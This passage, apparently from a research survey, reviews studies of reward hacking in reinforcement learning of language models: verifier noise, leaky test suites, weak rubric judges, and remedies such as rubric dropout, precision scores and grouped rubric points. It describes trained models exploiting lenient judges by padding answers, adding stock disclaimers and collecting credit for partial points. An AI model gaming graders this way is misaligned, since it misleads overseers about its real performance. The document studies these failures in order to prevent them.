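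The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, because their experiments tested different errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach this conclusion in *Checking the Checkers* from a survey of 58 studies. Random errors mostly slow learning, but can also lower the final result when training time is limited. Errors that a model can learn to trigger may stop or reverse its progress, even if they are rare at first.

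The 15% noise rate in the access-rule experiment measures something different from Plesner and colleagues' rate, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Arunkumar and colleagues gave each of ten features a 15% chance of a mistake, so about 80% of explanations contained at least one mistake. The replication found much less damage at this rate, so the original result may not be typical.

Persistent errors aren't always harmful. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on programming tasks with their original tests, about three per task. These tests consistently accept certain wrong programs, which inflated the reward by 8.37 points. But on new tasks, the main model scored only 0.20 points lower than one trained with about a hundred tests per task. An audit of programs written before training took little compute and predicted well which tasks would reward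 wrong answers (a correlation of 0.80).

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer an explanation for the different outcomes. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems and varied how many problems the verifier accepted the same wrong answer for, while keeping its error rate constant. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. Afterwards, the share was 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted for only one problem and 16% when the same one was accepted for all 64. The 16% figure varied widely between runs, but the share rose as more problems had the same accepted wrong answer at every learning rate that allowed stable training.

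The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so when the verifier accepts a wrong answer on one problem, that answer becomes more likely on all of them, and when it rejects the answer, it becomes less likely. Two corrections that removed the same number of verifier errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart, depending on whether they removed mistakes that the model repeated across problems.

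This would fit both the access rules and Zhang's programs. Padding is rewarded on every request, whereas a program that wrongly passes one task's tests is usually useless for the next task. If the same holds for factual writing, wrongly accepting a false date in one biography matters much less than accepting the same stock sentence in all of them.

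## Weak and strong judges of completeness checklists

The access-rule experiment had an exact list of reasons for every decision. For an open question in medicine or science, someone has to write a rubric, which lists the points a good answer should contain and gives each a weight. During training, a language model judge marks each point as met or unmet, and the reward is the share of the total weight that belongs to points marked as met. A rubric therefore measures recall against a list written in advance, like the claims that Jhaveri and colleagues extracted from transcripts, but the list is usually not drawn from a source document.

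*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained models with a weak judge and with a strong one. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then regraded the same answers to identify undeserved credit.

### Undeserved credit

The measure compares the model at two checkpoints, 25 training steps apart. It takes the points that the judge credits at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one:

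undeserved share = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

Suppose a rubric for a question about the Harrow Bridge has five points.

| Point (weight) | Judge, step 100 | Judge, step 125 | Panel members rejecting it at step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the year of opening (3) | met | met | 0 |
| Names the designer and her profession (5) | unmet | met | 3 |
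| Explains why the trams stopped (4) | unmet | met | 0 |
| Lists three later repairs (3) | unmet | met | 2 |
| Mentions the second crossing (2) | unmet | unmet | 3 |

The judge's reward rises from 3/17 to 15/17. The new credits have a total weight of 12, and the whole panel rejects credits worth 5, so 42% of the increase is undeserved. If a majority vote were enough to reject a credit, the repairs would also count as undeserved and the share would be 67%. Mahmoud and colleagues required a unanimous vote to keep their estimates low.

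### Training with each judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained their main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. They calculated the undeserved share on 300 test questions in each subject.

| Judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Undeserved share of new credit |
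|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The starting value of 39% mostly reflects errors GPT-4o-mini made before training had any effect. It wrongly credited about 10% of all medical points in the untrained model's answers. Because those answers met under a third of the points, roughly a third of its credit was already undeserved. The rise to 65% is the sign of exploitation, although the share would also rise if genuine improvements became rarer. The rewards help rule out rarer improvements as the only explanation. The panel's reward for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising until about the end.

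Larger models had the same problem. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, the undeserved share for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the panel gave their answers higher scores overall.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. That drop is about a fifth of the gain by the paper's own figures, though the paper calls it a quarter. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

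Someone training with a weak judge would want to stop near the point where the panel's reward peaks, but the weak judge's reward doesn't show where that is. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require a judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, had the model write ten answers to each question, and measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write as if it had the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak.

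Even the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when its prompt included the rubric, about twice the best score that training achieved without the rubric in the prompt. But many rubric points state the required fact, so the model could copy facts it didn't know.

### What the judges wrongly accepted

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each of the 53,447 undeserved credits, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three kinds. The examples below illustrate each kind with invented answers to one real rubric point. The point requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

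In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a point. An answer might compare plasma with red cells but never mention dilution. Most of these answers missed a second requirement, and a few gave lists that were too short.

In about 35% of cases, the judge credited something the answer had only implied. For example, if an answer states that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, a lenient judge might assume that the writer meant dilution. This group also includes answers that make a recommendation but omit the required reason for it.

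In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related statement instead of the required one, such as "blood volume increases during pregnancy". Usually the answer was only on the right topic.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in similar proportions for both. Splitting compound points into single claims might prevent many mistakes of the first kind, where the judge gives full credit for half of a point, but it wouldn't help with the other two.

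### When the checklist is at fault

Even a perfect judge can reward only what the rubric asks for. To separate this problem from grading errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the untrained model's answers on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

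The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics.

| Model | Completeness | Factual correctness | Conciseness | Relevance | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.56 | 4.85 | 5.71 | 5.91 | 5.76 | 4.91 |
| Trained | 5.63 | 4.00 | 2.80 | 4.82 | 5.61 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The rubrics did little to discourage long answers, because 90.2% of their weight was on criteria that reward something for being present and only 8.6% was on criteria that reward the absence of errors or other faults. The trained model met 42.5% of the presence criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the absence criteria, down from 51.6%. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer.

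Some of the points seem odd even as a measure of completeness. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a RubricHub rubric for a question about the age at which children typically get a common elbow injury. One point requires the answer to use each of two names for the injury at least twice, another requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and a third requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". Other points in the same rubric call for a brief answer.

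The lower rating for factual correctness may reflect longer answers rather than lower precision. The panel's instructions tie this rating to the number of false claims, so a longer answer can score worse with the same share of errors. In a separate analysis, answers that met more of the rubric tended to contain more false claims, but meeting more of the rubric had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false (−0.03). The model seems to have added material at about its usual error rate. More false claims are still worse for a patient, even if the error rate stays the same.

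A better judge made the drop in overall rating smaller but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively.

### Whether to trust the panel

The panel also consists of models, which may share the judges' mistakes or make others. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore compared both the judges and the panel's models with medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 rubric points in each subject as met or unmet. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet points.

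| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

These results are a reason to trust the panel over GPT-4o-mini, but not over GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did. So some of the 15% to 28% of new credit that looked undeserved with the strong judge may be ordinary disagreement between that judge and the panel. The figures are lower bounds, as Mahmoud and colleagues call them, only if the panel is nearly always right when it is unanimous.

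The experts also marked answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained to satisfy a judge. Like the audit in the access-rule experiment, this check therefore doesn't cover models that have been.

Scores of about 80 are not hard to reach. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored about 78 against physicians. Agreement among model judges is also weak evidence that they agree with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that rewording rubrics to make them clearer increased agreement among model judges but not their agreement with people.

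A judge's agreement score also doesn't fully predict how well a model will learn from that judge. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial rubrics with up to twelve judges. On difficult HealthBench questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with three leading models about equally often. Gemma was still among the best judges for training, while training with Qwen3 8B made the model worse. One likely reason is that agreement, unlike selection error, doesn't measure how well a judge ranks whole answers.

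On average across all three subjects, the Gemma judge came within 0.010 of the best score, and its marking cost 98.8% less than the leading models', so a cheap judge isn't necessarily weak. But Plesner and colleagues scored the trained models with the same kind of rubric and didn't test specifically for exploitation, so their result doesn't show what the rubrics leave out.

### Changing the rubric during training

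Yang and colleagues tried to make a weak judge harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's points at every training step, so a stock phrase that satisfies one point earns nothing in many steps. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers as a check.

Dropping half the points helped most clearly in science. Late in training, Claude gave an 8-billion-parameter model an average score of 57.4 with half the points dropped, compared with 50.4 with none dropped. The share of points that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5%. In medicine, the score rose only from 28.2 to 30.1, and that share fell from 40.4% to 37.2%.

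Almost all of these are single runs, and dropping points only slowed the decline. The ordinary science run peaked at 67.5, so stopping it there would have worked better than continuing with the random rubrics. That requires knowing when a run has peaked, which the signal from Mahmoud and colleagues might help identify.

### Adding precision to the checklist

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines the rubric with a precision score to address the rubric's weakness. For each rubric point, a program divides one unit of credit among the sentences that address it. If four sentences advise seeing a doctor, each gets a quarter. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets for the answer. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, which is stricter than the share of supported claims. The reward is the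 F1 of this precision and the rubric score.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same medical collection, and GPT-5.4 scored the results. The win rate is against the untrained model.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Rubric only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Rubric with two general points added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
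| Rubric with more weight on avoiding faults | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Overall preference of a judge | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| Rubric and precision | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The two general points required everything in the answer to be necessary and factually correct. They made little difference, probably because these rubrics already have about 30 points on average. A separate precision score can't be outweighed by the number of rubric points. It lowered recall by about three points compared with the rubric alone, but raised the win rate from 3.1% to 68.0%. Using a judge's overall preference gave nearly the same win rate but lower recall.

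The precision score prevents repetition like that in one answer from the rubric-only model. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, the model gave a reasonable reply, ended it with "Stay well! Qwen", and then answered the question again several times.

The new reward mainly prevented a loss of accuracy. GPT-5.4 rated the factual correctness of the model trained with it at 4.81 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for the untrained model and 3.77 for the model trained only on the rubric. The method also relies more heavily on the rubric, because a useful sentence now lowers the reward if the rubric omits the point it makes.

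### Points that cannot replace one another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that the fault lies in summing rubric points, because several easy points can make up for missing the one that matters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", a model trained on summed points replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two requirements, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in text.

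The proposed method, ProRubric, sorts the points into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all its points. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on HealthBench. "Appropriateness" is the score on separate requirements that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training.

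| Training | Appropriateness | Rubric coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Summed points | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Summed points, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same points in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of the lost appropriateness, while grouping the same points recovered about a third. This raises a doubt about Ryu and colleagues' method, whose gains came with much shorter answers. Neither team tested the other's remedy, so it isn't clear whether a precision score would also restore appropriateness.

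ProRubric remained far below the untrained model on appropriateness. Training the model to imitate the example answers supplied with the RubricHub data gave a much higher appropriateness score, 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. This training lowered the model's score on medical exam questions by 5.7 points, a loss that ProRubric avoided. But for the consultations, good example answers were more useful than any of the rubric rewards compared.
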